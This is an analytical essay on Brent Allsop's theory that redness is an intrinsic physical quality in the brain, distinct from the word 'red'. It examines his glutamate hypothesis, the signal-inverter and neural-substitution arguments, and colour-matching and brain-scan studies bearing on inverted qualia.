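# Brent Allsop on redness and the word "red"

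## What Allsop means by red, redness and the word "red"

Brent Allsop (born 1959) is an American technologist and transhumanist who writes about consciousness. He founded Canonizer, a website where people sign competing statements of opinion, called camps, so that visitors can see how much support each one has. In its profile *Brent Allsop*, the Mormon Transhumanist Association credits him with decades of advocacy for life extension.

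Allsop's main claim is that conscious knowledge consists of physical qualities, such as the redness a person experiences when looking at a strawberry, whereas words and computer data are signs that mean nothing until something interprets them. Philosophers call such felt qualities qualia (singular quale). The philosopher Michael Tye writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* that it is difficult to deny that qualia exist in the broad sense of the term, which covers how red looks and how a pain feels. Philosophers disagree about whether qualia are intrinsic, but Allsop thinks an experience has them in itself, whatever its relations to other things and whatever it represents.

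Allsop hopes to remove the explanatory gap. Joseph Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, compared two identities. Once we know that heat is the motion of molecules, physics and chemistry show how moving molecules do everything that heat does, and nothing about heat is left unexplained. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, that would explain why an injured person pulls away, but not why pain feels the way it does. Colour raises the same problem. A full physical account of what happens in someone looking at a ripe red apple seems to fit just as well with the apple looking green to them. Levine concluded that even if some identities between feelings and brain states are true, we cannot determine which ones. Allsop accepts that there is a gap but rejects this conclusion. He blames much of the trouble on vocabulary, and he expects experiments to find the right identity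 once people can say what they are looking for.

### The strawberry and the two definitions

In *Physicists Don't Understand Color*, Allsop (2023) treats perception as a chain of causes. The surface of a ripe strawberry reflects light of about 650 nanometres, which the retina turns into a signal. The optic nerve carries the signal into the brain, and after much further processing the person has what Allsop calls knowledge of the strawberry. By "knowledge" he means the strawberry as it appears in experience, not a belief or a stored fact, and he takes this to be something physical in the brain. In the talk *Detecting Qualia*, he stressed that every link in the chain has its own properties. The light is nothing like the strawberry's surface, and the nerve signal is nothing like the light. Each carries information about the surface only in the sense that something further along the chain can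 interpret it that way.

Allsop defines red and redness as properties at the two ends of this chain. Red is the property of the strawberry, which starts the process by reflecting light of about 650 nanometres. Redness is the property of our knowledge of red things, which is the final result of the process. Allsop calls both properties intrinsic, but the term suits redness better than red, since he identifies red by what a surface does to light. He suggests that physicists define colour by light only because light is the link they can easily measure before the process continues inside the skull.

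Ordinary English uses the one word "red" for the fruit, the light and the experience, and Allsop calls any such language "qualia blind". When somebody calls a thing red, it is unclear which of these properties they mean. The title of Allsop's article has the same problem. Physicists do understand colour if colour means wavelengths, but Allsop means that they do not know the "colorness" of anything. With separate words, a person can sensibly say "My redness is like your greenness, both of which we call red". This means that two people experience the same fruit differently, though both call it red.

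Allsop sometimes breaks his own rule. He writes in the same article that the only way to learn what the word "red" means is to have someone point to an example of a red quality. By his definition of red, that is false, because a person blind from birth can learn that red things reflect light near 650 nanometres. The remark makes sense only if it is about the word "redness".

### Signs that need a dictionary

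The word "red" has neither property. It is an abstract representation that must be interpreted, and anything physical can carry it, including ink, a sound or a row of Morse dots, none of which has to look red. The plainest case is a bit. A 1 can be five volts on a wire or a hole in a strip of paper, and a program that depends on it will give the same answer either way. In *Representational Qualia Theory*, a paper he had finished in 2001, Allsop (2010) wrote that designers of virtual reality software intend it not to matter what carries the ones and zeros, as long as something interprets them properly, so a software rainbow has no colour in it.

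Allsop uses the word "dictionary" for whatever links a sign to what it stands for. In the talk he calls this link a mapping function, and he calls the information on the sign's side "zombie information". He also uses "dictionary" for the link between a physical description of something in the brain and that thing's quality. Nobody has this second dictionary yet. Its central entry would answer the question he repeats throughout his work: which of all the things science can describe in the brain is redness?

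Allsop says that redness itself needs no dictionary. This is plausible if it means that a person who experiences redness doesn't have to look anything up to find out what redness is like. It is not plausible if it means that redness needs nothing to link it to what it represents, such as the surface of a strawberry. As a representation, redness is as arbitrary as a word. Allsop made this point himself in 2010, when he wrote that the surface of a tree is "only arbitrarily related" to the quale a brain uses for it. Another brain could use greenness for ripe strawberries and do just as well. So something must link redness to ripe strawberries too, presumably the wiring of the visual system in a person's case. If Allsop is right, redness differs from a word because it has a character of its own before anyone uses it to represent something.

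The main figure in his article illustrates this. The journal version shows two people and a robot, and a later version, in *Physicists Don't Yet Understand Color Qualities* (Allsop, 2023), adds a third person. They all take in the same information about a red thing and call it red. Person A represents it with redness and Person B with greenness, so A and B could truthfully exchange the sentence about "my redness" and "your greenness". Person C uses another quality. Allsop mentions people with achromatopsia, who see everything in black and white, as real perceivers whose qualities must be very different. The robot, R, represents red with the word "red", and there is nothing that this representation is like.

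All four could apply "red" to the right fruit, so an experimenter who attended only to their use of the word would put them in one class. Allsop separates the people from the robot. A, B and C each have a different quality, while R has none and needs a dictionary for its sign to mean anything. The figure explains his distinction very well, but it is not evidence for it, because Allsop stipulates what goes on inside each of the four.

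### Direct apprehension and binding

Allsop thinks we can know the physical world in two ways. One is perception through the senses, which always depends on a chain of causes and can go wrong at any link. The other is what he calls direct apprehension, in which a person knows a quality by having it in experience, with no chain in between. He holds that the people in the figure know their own qualities this way and cannot be mistaken about them. In 2010 he gave the example of a spoon in a glass of water. We may be wrong that the spoon is bent, he wrote, but we know with complete certainty what our knowledge of the spoon is like.

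Seeing a strawberry requires joining a patch of redness to the other patches and to the fruit's shape, smell and name. Allsop calls this joining computational binding. An ordinary computer does something comparable when its processor loads a few numbers into registers and compares them, going through an image pixel by pixel. He says a brain binds the qualities directly, and a great many at once, which is why somebody who sees a strawberry among its leaves is aware of the redness and the greenness together and of how they differ. Whatever is not bound in, such as a memory nobody is recalling, stays subconscious. He therefore defines consciousness as "Computationally bound elemental intrinsic qualities like redness and greenness".

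Allsop says that some mechanism must do the binding, but he doesn't say what it is. The definition also assumes that the brain contains qualities to bind, which he argues for separately.

### The signal inverter

Coloured glasses can make a strawberry look green, but they prove little, since they change the light that reaches the eye and a physicist can put the green look down to green light. Allsop therefore moves the change further in. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

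1. A strawberry reflects red light, and that light reaches the retina.
2. A device just behind the retina turns the signal that red light normally produces into the signal that green light normally produces.
3. The strawberry now looks green to the person.
4. Neither the strawberry nor the light has changed, so the greenness is not a quality of either.
5. The greenness must then be a quality of what lies at the end of the chain, the person's knowledge of the strawberry.

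Since that knowledge is in the brain, something in the brain has greenness, and by the same reasoning something in an ordinary perceiver's brain has redness. In the 2010 paper, Allsop made the argument using a green tree and a splice in the optic nerve, and said it "proves" that colours are in our brain.

The first three steps are reasonable as a thought experiment, and they show that how a thing looks depends on processing behind the eye. The last two also assume, though Allsop does not say so, that when something looks green, something present must have greenness. Other devices do not work that way. Crossed wires can make a fuel gauge read empty when the tank is full, even though no part of the gauge is empty. Allsop could answer that a gauge reading is an abstract representation, which a driver has to interpret, and that an experience is not. That may be right, but then the inverter argument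 relies on the distinction between redness and "red" that it was supposed to support.

In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), U. T. Place identified the missing premise as a mistake, which he called the phenomenological fallacy. The mistake is to suppose that people who describe how things look are describing the literal properties of objects on a sort of internal cinema screen. His example is a green after-image. There is no green object in front of the person and nothing green in their brain. According to Place, the person who reports the after-image is saying only that they are having the sort of experience they normally have when they look at a green patch of light. We learn the colours of things first, and later describe our experiences by reference to the things that usually cause them. Place thought that consciousness might well be a brain process, in the way that lightning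 is a motion of electric charges, but he denied that the process would have to be green.

Place can account for the inverter. It puts the person into the state that green things normally cause, and the person reports that state in the usual words. But Allsop's spoon looks very much like the fallacy. Allsop says the real spoon is straight but our knowledge of it is most definitely bent, while Place would say that nothing in the situation is bent.

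Allsop has two replies that bear on this, though he aimed both at the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett had accused theories of consciousness of assuming an inner theatre with someone watching the show. Allsop's first reply is that his theory has no watcher, because a person's sense of being a self behind the eyes is one more piece of knowledge in the brain, alongside the knowledge of the strawberry. This removes the watcher but keeps the coloured picture, which is what Place objected to. Allsop's second reply answers the objection that a surgeon would see redness in the brain if it were there. He says the surgeon sees the brain through a chain of causes that includes light and a retina, and the greyness that results is a quality of the surgeon's knowledge. The surgeon therefore can't learn from it which qualities the tissue has. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects redness in the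 brain because nobody has seen it there, but it shows only that redness could be in the brain, and the inverter was meant to show a good deal more than that.

A different objection comes from introspection. In *The Intrinsic Quality of Experience*, Gilbert Harman (1990) describes Eloise, who is looking at a tree. If she were looking at a painting of a unicorn, she could turn her attention from the unicorn to the paint, but she cannot turn it from the tree to her experience in the same way. The colours she experiences all seem to belong to the tree and its surroundings, not to her experience. Harman invites readers to try this with a tree and predicts that they will find only features of the tree. If he is right, people apprehend redness, or seem to, as a quality of the strawberry, and nobody directly apprehends it as a quality of their own knowledge.

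Allsop half agrees with Harman. He says that we naively take redness to be the strawberry's, and in a section of the 2010 paper called "The Great Deception" he argues that experience misleads us about perception, since we seem to look out through our eyes at the world when information only travels inwards. So he can accept everything Harman finds and still deny that it shows where the redness is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on qualia reports a more careful version of this reply from the philosopher Ned Block. Block holds that introspection tells us what an experience of blue is like, but that whether this is a matter of intrinsic properties of the experience is a question for theory rather than introspection. He also points to blurred vision, where a person seems able to notice the blur as well as the thing seen.

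This reply limits what Allsop can claim for direct apprehension, which he wants to be infallible. If experience deceives us about what has the redness, then direct apprehension can be infallible only about what redness is like. The claim that redness belongs to something in the brain then rests on an argument, which could be wrong.

I think Allsop's best answer would be to give up the coloured picture altogether. In *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, David Papineau defends the view that conscious sensory experiences are intrinsic states of people, with no essential relation to any further object or property. Someone who holds this view can agree with Place that nothing in the head is green in the way a leaf is green, and that we name our experiences after their usual causes. "Greenness" would then name the character of a state, which the state could have without being a green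 thing that anyone looks at. The strawberry and the light are the same before and after the inverter's swap while the experience differs, so something in the person must differ. Allsop's separate words for red and redness leave room for this answer, but he does not spell it out, and it still needs further support. Place would also say that something in the person differs, so the inverter does not settle whether that inner difference is itself the difference between redness and greenness.

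### Two theories with almost the same name

Allsop calls his position representational qualia theory, but it is close to the opposite of the representationalism of Michael Tye and Fred Dretske. By "representational" Allsop means an old view of perception, on which we are aware of the world through a model of it in the brain, and qualia are what the model is made of. He traces this view to Descartes and thinks the independent researcher Steve Lehar has developed it best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000), Tye and Dretske hold that the qualities are what experience represents. On their view, when a tomato looks red to someone, the redness is a quality of the tomato and not of the experience, even if the tomato is hallucinated and does not exist.

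The encyclopedia's example of Bertie, who has a green after-image, shows how Allsop differs from Tye and Dretske. Bertie is experiencing a green thing, but there is no physical green thing inside or outside his head, so the green thing, it seems, is not physical. All three want to avoid that conclusion. Allsop would say that something inside the head does have greenness. Tye and Dretske say that the green thing Bertie experiences is not an actual thing, any more than Pegasus is.

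They can deal with the signal inverter in the same way. Both hold, roughly, that a brain state represents green because its function is to indicate green things. The device triggers that state in front of a red strawberry, so the state misrepresents the fruit. Dretske goes further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that nothing intrinsic to the brain makes the difference between a red quality and a green one. On this kind of account, the greenness belongs to nothing real, which some philosophers find hard to accept. The alternative is that a smooth green patch in someone's visual field just is a neural state. The encyclopedia calls that implausible, and Allsop's theory requires something like it.

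Allsop reports that more than 43 of the 69 participants in Canonizer's survey of theories of consciousness supported the representational qualia camp in 2023. He grants that the sample is small, and its members chose to take part. He was surprised that supporters of Dennett's theory had placed their camp under the representational qualia camp, although Dennett is well known for attacking qualia. A statement that Dennett's supporters can sign probably commits its signatories to little of what Allsop means by redness.

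The two theories do agree about the word. Tye and Dretske accept that somebody can represent red by saying "red" aloud, sending it in Morse code or writing "rouge" on a blackboard, without anything looking red to anyone. Dretske therefore also requires the representation to be sensory, and Tye requires it to be nonconceptual, so that the perceiver need not have words for what it represents. On the usual version of the view, the representation must come from a human visual system or something that functions like one. Allsop's robot, as he describes it, fails that test because it has only a word. A robot with the right kind of visual system might pass, but Allsop would still want to know which quality, if any, its knowledge had.

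## Glutamate as a candidate for redness, and how the idea could be tested

Allsop's favourite example of something in the brain that might be redness is glutamate, a small molecule that nerve cells use to signal to one another. On this hypothesis, a conscious mind experiences redness whenever it binds glutamate into its experience, and this redness is the same in every mind. Allsop also suggests that glutamate may react the way it does in a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, because of some quality it has, and that for all we know this quality is redness. A chemist describing the reaction and a person describing how a strawberry looks would then be describing the same thing.

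An identity like this would fail if somebody experienced redness with no glutamate involved, or bound glutamate and experienced something else. Allsop nearly always talks about the first case, but the second is the more immediate problem for him.

### A world with three colours

Allsop explained the idea to Stathis Papaioannou in *Do digital computers feel?* (2017), a thread on a transhumanist mailing list, by describing a "simplified theoretical world". This world has only three colours, red, green and white. Glutamate has redness, glycine has greenness and aspartate has whiteness. A single neuron binds them, so a person is aware of all three at once. The optic nerve carries separate red and green signals, which an experimenter can easily swap.

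The binding neuron also compares patches of the scene. If one patch arrives as glutamate and another as glycine, the neuron signals that they differ, and the person can say so. A scientist watching from outside would call the neuron a glutamate detector, while the person would call it a redness detector.

The sentence "My redness is like your greenness, both of which we call red" can be explained here with two people, A and B, looking at the same strawberry. The red signal releases glutamate in A's brain and glycine in B's, so A experiences redness and B experiences greenness. When they look at a leaf, the reverse happens. Both learned the word "red" from people pointing at strawberries, so both call the strawberry red, and no ordinary conversation would reveal the difference. The sentence is true if "is like" means "does the same job as", but false if it means "resembles", because the two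 qualities are different in this world. With the right dictionary, A could say more plainly that red things release glutamate in A's brain and glycine in B's.

### What glutamate does in a real brain

Allsop calls the glutamate idea "probably an overly simplistic hypothesis", if only because there are so many shades of red, and says he uses it because it is simple and easy to refute. He told Papaioannou in 2017 that experimenters would have to find what actually fills the roles his simplified model gives to three chemicals and a single binding neuron.

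A worse difficulty for the hypothesis than the shades of red is that glutamate is the main excitatory transmitter throughout the cortex. Cells use it to make other cells fire when a person sees a leaf, hears a bell or does a sum, and anyone who takes the hypothesis literally has to explain why all of this isn't redness. Allsop can say that only glutamate bound into experience counts, but the cells that respond to green also signal with glutamate, and they presumably contribute to the bound experience too. If their glutamate isn't redness, something else makes the difference, such as where the cells are or what they connect to, and that would be a better candidate for redness than glutamate. He could instead suppose that the binding mechanism reads a special set of synapses, which use glutamate for red and glycine for green. Nobody has found such a code, and glycine works mainly in the brainstem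 and spinal cord, where it usually stops cells from firing.

A different problem with the claim about causes is that nothing in how a transmitter works seems to need redness. As Papaioannou explained to Allsop, one neuron releases transmitter molecules, which attach to receptor proteins on the next neuron, rather as a key fits a lock. In many receptors this opens channels that let charged particles through, which changes the voltage across the cell's membrane and can set off a spike. The spike travels down the cell and releases transmitter at the far end.

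Allsop could reply that chemistry describes what glutamate does, while redness is what glutamate is like in itself. In *Chat GPT easily gets qualities and can probably describes them better* (2025), another mailing-list thread, he places the hypothesis within Russellian monism, the view that physics describes how matter behaves and that felt qualities, or something underlying them, are the intrinsic nature of that matter. This makes the hypothesis compatible with everything Papaioannou said, but it also means that no study of glutamate's chemistry alone could confirm it.

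### Why that level?

Jason Resch defends functionalism, the view that what a system does determines what it experiences. In *Why stop at glutamate?* (2023), he asked Allsop why he had picked molecules. Resch listed eighteen levels of organisation, all of them physical, from the whole brain through networks, neurons and proteins down to quantum fields. A molecule is a pattern of activity in quantum fields. If that kind of pattern can be redness, why can't a larger one, such as the processing in the visual cortex, be redness too?

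Allsop replied that any level is possible, though he doubts that new physics will be necessary. His reason for looking at a low level was that we see thousands of small patches of colour at once, and any one can change from redness to greenness while the rest stay the same, so redness can't be the state of a whole brain module. He guessed that the quality belongs to molecules or proteins, and that the binding happens at around the level of structures inside cells.

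This rules out less than he suggests. A module has many parts that can change independently, and a pattern of firing in a small group of neurons could change for one patch alone. Resch's larger patterns therefore remain possible, provided they are not too large.

If glutamate fails, Allsop says, you move on to something else, at any level, until you find what is responsible for a patch of redness. Experiments can refute each candidate, but no number of failures would refute the claim that something in the brain has redness, a claim he treats as certain.

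The Canonizer survey doesn't support glutamate in particular. The majority that Allsop counted there had signed the representational qualia camp, which leaves open what has the quality. In 2025 he told Papaioannou that many of the sub-camps within it had "far more support" than glutamate.

Dennett's place there shows how much disagreement the umbrella covers. In *Currently leading "qualia" camp attacking Dennett's "mistake"*, an open letter to Dennett and the philosopher Keith Frankish, Allsop (2012) asked whether a group of functionalists were right that Dennett denied only that experiences have magical properties beyond the causal workings of physics. In a follow-up on the PhilPapers forum, Allsop reported that Dennett's response had led to a new camp for Dennett's theory. By Allsop's account, Dennett "admits there is something there" but thinks it best to ignore qualia, or to "quine" them,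 Dennett's joking verb for denying something that seems obvious. People who follow that advice will not look for a molecule with redness.

### Three ways to communicate a quality

Allsop describes three ways one person could learn what another's experience is like if experimenters found a good candidate. He calls this "effing the ineffable".

The weakest method relies on a dictionary from brain science that matches physical things to qualities. Experimenters find out which physical thing is redness, look for it in two people's brains and tell them whether their qualities match. Allsop admits that this assumes the same stuff, behaving in the same way, has the same quality in everybody.

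A stronger way is to give oneself a new quality. If researchers found something in nature with a quality that nobody had experienced, they could call the quality "grue", bind it into their own consciousness and say, "That is what grue is like". Allsop applies a similar thought to Thomas Nagel's question of what it is like to be a bat. If an engineer made a bat use your redness to represent the insects it detects by echo, you would know what that part of the bat's knowledge was like.

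The strongest test would be to join two brains. Allsop says the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, already binds the two halves of what we see into one experience. A "neural ponytail", like the one in the film *Avatar*, might do the same for two people. If A and B joined up and then hugged, they would see both in front of and behind them, with the colours of one view inverted relative to the other. Allsop thinks they could not be mistaken about the difference.

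Resch objected to the dictionary in the 2025 thread. He argued that even if he scanned a thousand brains and the scans matched, he would still have to decide whether to compare chemistry, neural activity or function, and any choice would assume a theory of mind.

The simplified world supports Allsop's point. A sees the strawberry with glutamate, B sees it with glycine, and both say it looks red. Each chemical may have a fixed quality, so that B is experiencing greenness, or both may experience redness, produced by different chemicals in different brains. Swapping the chemicals would not show which is true, because on either account both would say that the strawberry now looks the way leaves do. This also makes the glutamate hypothesis harder to refute than Allsop suggests. If B reports seeing red without glutamate, a defender can say that B's word "red" has always stood for greenness. Clearer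 evidence would have to come from changes within one person, or from connecting two people's brains.

### Would a joined brain know?

Resch doubted that joining brains would work either, and gave the example of one person who loves chocolate and another who hates it. When the joined brain tastes chocolate, it might love it, hate it or have a third reaction new to both people. In each case, at least one person's original experience would be missing. Allsop answered that chocolate is a needlessly complicated example. He said that complex experiences consist of elemental qualities, and that a joined subject could be aware of one person's redness with its bad associations and the other's redness with its good ones.

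Four days later, Resch questioned whether redness is elemental, because a red patch always has a place in a visual field and redness may depend on which other colours the person can see. He also argued that joining creates a new mind, which would have to use its new machinery to recall how tomatoes looked before. He wrote that memories are "newly generated experiences created by one's present brain", so the joined subject could be wrong about what either person's experience had been like.

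This is a good objection to Allsop's claim of infallibility. Even if the joined subject can't be wrong about its present experience, the experiment is meant to find out what A and B experienced when they were separate. To infer that, Allsop must assume that the physical state that has redness in A after the joining also had it before. He says the stronger methods don't need the assumption that the dictionary needs, but joining brains needs a version of it. This version is modest because it concerns the same tissue a few moments apart, and experimenters could check whether the activity in each visual cortex had changed.

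Resch then made the much stronger claim that no mind can know a state of consciousness other than the one it is in. This goes too far, because by the same standard nobody could know today what a strawberry looked like to them yesterday.

Allsop repeated his proposal in August 2025. He wrote that if Papaioannou's redness came from a different material, it should be possible to bind that material into Allsop's own experience, and Allsop could then say whether it was the same redness. Papaioannou replied that this would work only if the materials were compatible. He added that beings made of plasma inside stars might experience redness, and we would have no way to find out. Allsop pointed again to the brain's two hemispheres, but they grew together in one body, so they are poor evidence that a brain could bind any material at all.

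### The colour-blind monkeys

Resch also asked whether a colour-blind person's visual cortex would have the right circuits to take in someone else's colours. He said that when researchers gave monkeys new colour vision by editing genes in their retinas, the animals' neurons took several weeks to rewire.

The experiment is real, but its findings were different. In *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates*, Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues (2009) used a virus to carry a human gene for the missing light-sensitive pigment into the retinas of adult squirrel monkeys. They tested the colour vision of two treated monkeys, which earned juice by finding a coloured patch among grey dots. In more than a year of testing before treatment, both always failed to find patches of a certain blue-green and a certain red-violet. They began to succeed about 20 weeks after the injections,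 while untreated colour-blind monkeys continued to fail.

The improvement came when the new gene became strongly active, so Mancuso and colleagues concluded that rewiring was not responsible. They inferred this from timing in two animals. A later review, *Plasticity in perception*, says it remains uncertain how far the brain used existing pathways and how far it recalibrated.

The result still weakens Resch's example, since adult brains used a kind of colour signal they had never received before. Other evidence is more favourable to him. Some women have four types of cone cell instead of three, but according to *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision*, most don't gain an extra dimension of colour, probably because the cortex doesn't turn the extra signal into a usable contrast.

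Mancuso and colleagues also say they cannot know whether the monkeys have new inner sensations of red and green. A treated person could at least describe the change, which would be close to Allsop's experiment with grue. Resch would object that this person is no longer colour-blind, so no colour-blind person has learned what red looks like. That is true, but Allsop only needs someone to acquire a quality they previously lacked.

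### Matching colours without labels

Nobody can join two brains yet, but psychologists can compare how colours relate to one another for different people. In *Is my “red” your “red”?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people to judge the difference between pairs of colours drawn from a set of 93. Nobody judged more than 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, so the researchers pooled the judgments of 128 people at a time. They then made a map for each group, with similar colours close together.

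Comparisons of such maps usually assume from the start that my red corresponds to your red, which is the very thing in question. Kawakita and colleagues took the labels off and let a computer look for the matching that best preserved the distances. Let D(i,j) be the distance between colours i and j on one map, D′(k,l) the distance between colours k and l on the other, and Γ(i,k) the weight the matching gives to pairing i with k. Apart from a smoothing term, the method looks for the weights that minimise the sum, over all i, j, k and l, of

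(D(i,j) − D′(k,l))² × Γ(i,k) × Γ(j,l).

The sum is small when pairs of colours go to pairs that are about equally far apart. Only afterwards did the researchers check whether each colour had ended up with itself. The averages over 20 random pairs of groups were:

| Groups compared | Best match was the same colour | Same colour among the five best |
|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% |
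| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

The typical and colour-blind maps looked fairly similar overall, with a correlation of 0.66 in one comparison. But reds and greens lay close together on the colour-blind map, which was probably enough to spoil the matching.

These results count against a red-green inversion between the two groups. If most people in one group saw strawberries the way most people in the other saw leaves, and if similarity judgments depend on the qualities themselves, the method should have matched one group's reds with the other's greens. It could not have detected a few inverted individuals, because pooling each group's judgments would hide them. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that comparing individuals would take more than 4,000 judgments from each person.

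Matching maps do not show that the qualities are the same. Kawakita and colleagues call a match necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences. They mention that large language models can produce a colour map that matches people's, which they don't take as evidence that the models are conscious. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen discusses newer work by members of the same group and argues that if your red differs from mine, all your other colours may differ too, while the relations among them stay the same. A and B could then have identical maps and no quality in common. A mismatch is more informative, since it is hard to see how two people could have the same experiences if they disagree about which colours look alike.

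When Stuart LaForge, another member of the mailing list, showed him the study in *Quantitative Qualia and the Science of Redness* (2025), Allsop welcomed it. He added that a words-only intelligence could model colour qualities in this way but, having never experienced them, would not know what the words stood for.

### One map for many brains

Allsop also objects to how researchers reconstruct what people see from brain scans. They fit a separate map from brain activity to stimulus for each person, so if one brain represented red things with greenness, its map would correct for the difference. He wants researchers to compare the physical activity itself across many brains, including those of colour-blind people. Comparing responses to shiny red things and shiny green things, for example, might separate the activity that goes with shininess from the activity that goes with colour.

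Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels have since done something close to this. *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you’re seeing* (Dolan, 2025) reports that they scanned 15 people with functional MRI while black-and-white checkerboards moved across the field of view, and used only these scans to align the brains with one another. The participants also looked at red, green and yellow rings at two levels of brightness. According to Technology Networks' *Do We All See Red the Same Way?*, a computer model learned the colour patterns from all but one of the participants and then identified which colour the remaining person was seeing with accuracy significantly better than chance.

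Each brain still had its own alignment, but this was fitted without using colour, so it could not have corrected for an inverted response to red and green. If one participant's brain had responded to red the way the others responded to green, the model should have tended to identify the colour wrongly. The method worked partly because areas of the visual cortex favour different colours in different parts of the visual field, in a pattern that people share. In one area, for instance, the parts that handle the centre of gaze favoured yellow, while those that handle the periphery favoured red.

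If Allsop is right that the same stuff behaving in the same way has the same quality, the study gives some reason to expect that most people's redness is alike. The evidence is weak because the study covered only three colours and 15 people, all with normal colour vision. Bannert says that people's experiences might still differ drastically, since the relation between brain activity and experience could vary from person to person. Functional MRI also measures changes in blood oxygen over millimetres of tissue and does not identify transmitters. If A's glutamate and B's glycine produced the same activity in the same places, the model would classify both as red.

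## Whether redness depends on what the brain is made of

Allsop's distinction between redness and the word "red" leaves open which materials can have redness. In a mailing-list post, *The relevance of glutamate in color experience*, Allsop (2022) goes further and argues that nothing can replace whatever has it. An engineer can change what carries a bit and keep its meaning, but in his view redness is a fact about the thing that has it. Allsop predicts that something in the brain has redness and that "Nothing else in the universe has that redness quality". He concludes that, for redness, "substrate independence is impossible, by design".

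Even if redness is intrinsic, it doesn't follow that it depends on what the brain is made of. Mass is a standard example of an intrinsic property, and a block of lead can have the same mass as a block of ice. Similarly, glutamate and some quite different molecule might both have redness in themselves. To reach substrate dependence, Allsop needs the extra premise that only one kind of thing has redness. He states this premise as a prediction and doesn't derive it.

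### Replacing the parts of a brain

The main argument on the other side is the neural substitution argument. Papaioannou put it to Allsop in five steps in February 2017:

- A. The brain is a system made of parts.
- B. Each part interacts with its neighbours.
- C. If you replace a part with a different one that interacts with its neighbours in the same way, the whole system will behave as it did before.
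- D. If the old part was essential for qualia, the qualia will change but the behaviour will not.
- E. Think about what it would mean if D were true.

Behaviour includes speech, so in case D a person would say that strawberries look just as they always have, even though their experience of them had changed. Papaioannou thinks this is absurd and concludes that redness can't depend on any particular material or physics.

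In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that it would be absurd for redness to depend on what the brain is made of. He defends the principle of organizational invariance, according to which, if a system is conscious, any system with the same fine-grained functional organization has exactly the same experiences. Functional organization here means the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, whatever the parts are made of.

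Suppose the principle is false, and a silicon copy of you would see blue where you see red. Imagine a series of brains between yours and the copy's, each with another tenth of its neurons replaced by chips. Ten unnoticeable changes couldn't turn red into blue, so two neighbouring brains in the series must have noticeably different experiences. Chalmers imagines that you have the first of these two brains. A surgeon installs the chips that make the difference as a backup circuit, with a switch between the chips and the neurons they duplicate. When somebody flips the switch back and forth, the apple on your desk looks red, then blue, then red again. Chalmers calls this "dancing qualia". Yet both circuits affect the rest of your brain in the same way, so you don't exclaim, hesitate or even form the thought that something has changed.

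Chalmers argues that this is extremely implausible, because a rational person who was paying full attention could then miss a huge change in their own experience. He doesn't claim to have proved that it is impossible, and he allows a few exceptions, such as a shift between two shades of red too close to tell apart.

He also warns that the molecular details of our brains change all the time, so if qualia depended on such details, our qualia might be dancing now. Allsop can easily reply that the quality depends on the kind of molecule, so it stays the same when a brain replaces one glutamate molecule with another.

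### The glutamate and glycine swap

Papaioannou applied the argument to Allsop's simplified world, where glutamate has redness and glycine has greenness. If an experimenter replaced only the glutamate, the synapse would stop working, because glycine doesn't fit glutamate receptors. Replacing only the receptors would fail for the same reason. But suppose the experimenter replaced both. Glycine usually stops cells from firing, so Papaioannou had to stipulate glycine receptors that open channels similar to those the old receptors opened. The receiving neuron would then fire exactly when it did before, and so would every neuron after it, down to those that control the muscles used in speech. The person would say that strawberries look the same red as before the swap. Papaioannou asked Allsop where in this chain anything could lead the person to say something else.

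In *Theoretical Breakthrough?* (2017), Allsop replied by examining the neuron that compares the two colours. After the swap, both of its synapses have glycine, but it still signals that the colours differ. Allsop called this a "functional fallacy", because Papaioannou had kept the neuron's output by removing its ability to compare qualities. In a system that really bound the qualities together, the neuron would signal that they now matched, and the person could report that strawberries now looked like leaves. Allsop had also suggested binding the altered system to an identical, unaltered one, so that the person could notice the mismatch as it arose.

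Allsop is right that the neuron's output no longer tracks whether the two chemicals match. But an ordinary neuron responds only to the channels its receptors open, and the swap doesn't change those responses. Allsop's argument needs a neuron that can also detect which chemical is in each synapse, and he suggests that a physical or chemical coupling between the synapses might make this possible. In that case, glycine would affect the neuron differently from glutamate, and step C would not apply to the swap.

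Papaioannou could then ask for a replacement that reproduces the effects of the coupling too. Allsop anticipated this, and complained that functionalists can use the same "little trick" wherever he locates the comparison. But the argument is meant to apply to any part of any system, so this isn't a fault in it. The central disagreement is whether anything except glutamate, or whatever really has redness, could have all the same effects on its neighbours.

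### If the behaviour survives

Allsop has given two answers to the question of whether redness depends on what the brain is made of. One is that a copy of a person could behave just as the original did but lack the experience. In 1997 another mailing-list member, Leevi Marttila, asked what would happen if an advanced civilization replaced a person's neurons one by one with artificial ones. Allsop (1997) wrote in *The copy paradox* that if you simulated the whole process abstractly, "you could reproduce the behavior", but the subjective experience would be gone. On this view, abstract signals could make the hand pick the strawberry without the person being conscious of it.

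In December 2016 Allsop gave Papaioannou an example with the same implication. He described a neuron that fires when its two input synapses contain the same chemical, so that if one has glutamate, only glutamate in the other will make it fire. Allsop calls this an XOR gate, although a gate that fires when its inputs match is strictly an XNOR. He then replaced it piece by piece:

1. A silicon device takes the place of one input neuron. It puts out a positive voltage where the neuron would have released glutamate, and a translator turns that voltage back into glutamate for the comparing neuron.
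2. A silicon device takes the place of the comparing neuron. The remaining input neuron still releases glutamate, so a second translator turns this into a voltage.

The new gate produces the same outputs as the old one. Allsop argued that the difference between them still matters for consciousness, because one compares chemicals and the other compares voltages.

Functionalists agree that the materials are different but claim that this makes no difference to experience, and the example gives no evidence against this. Allsop also accepts step C when he grants that the silicon gate functions identically, which commits him to a change in experience that the person can't report.

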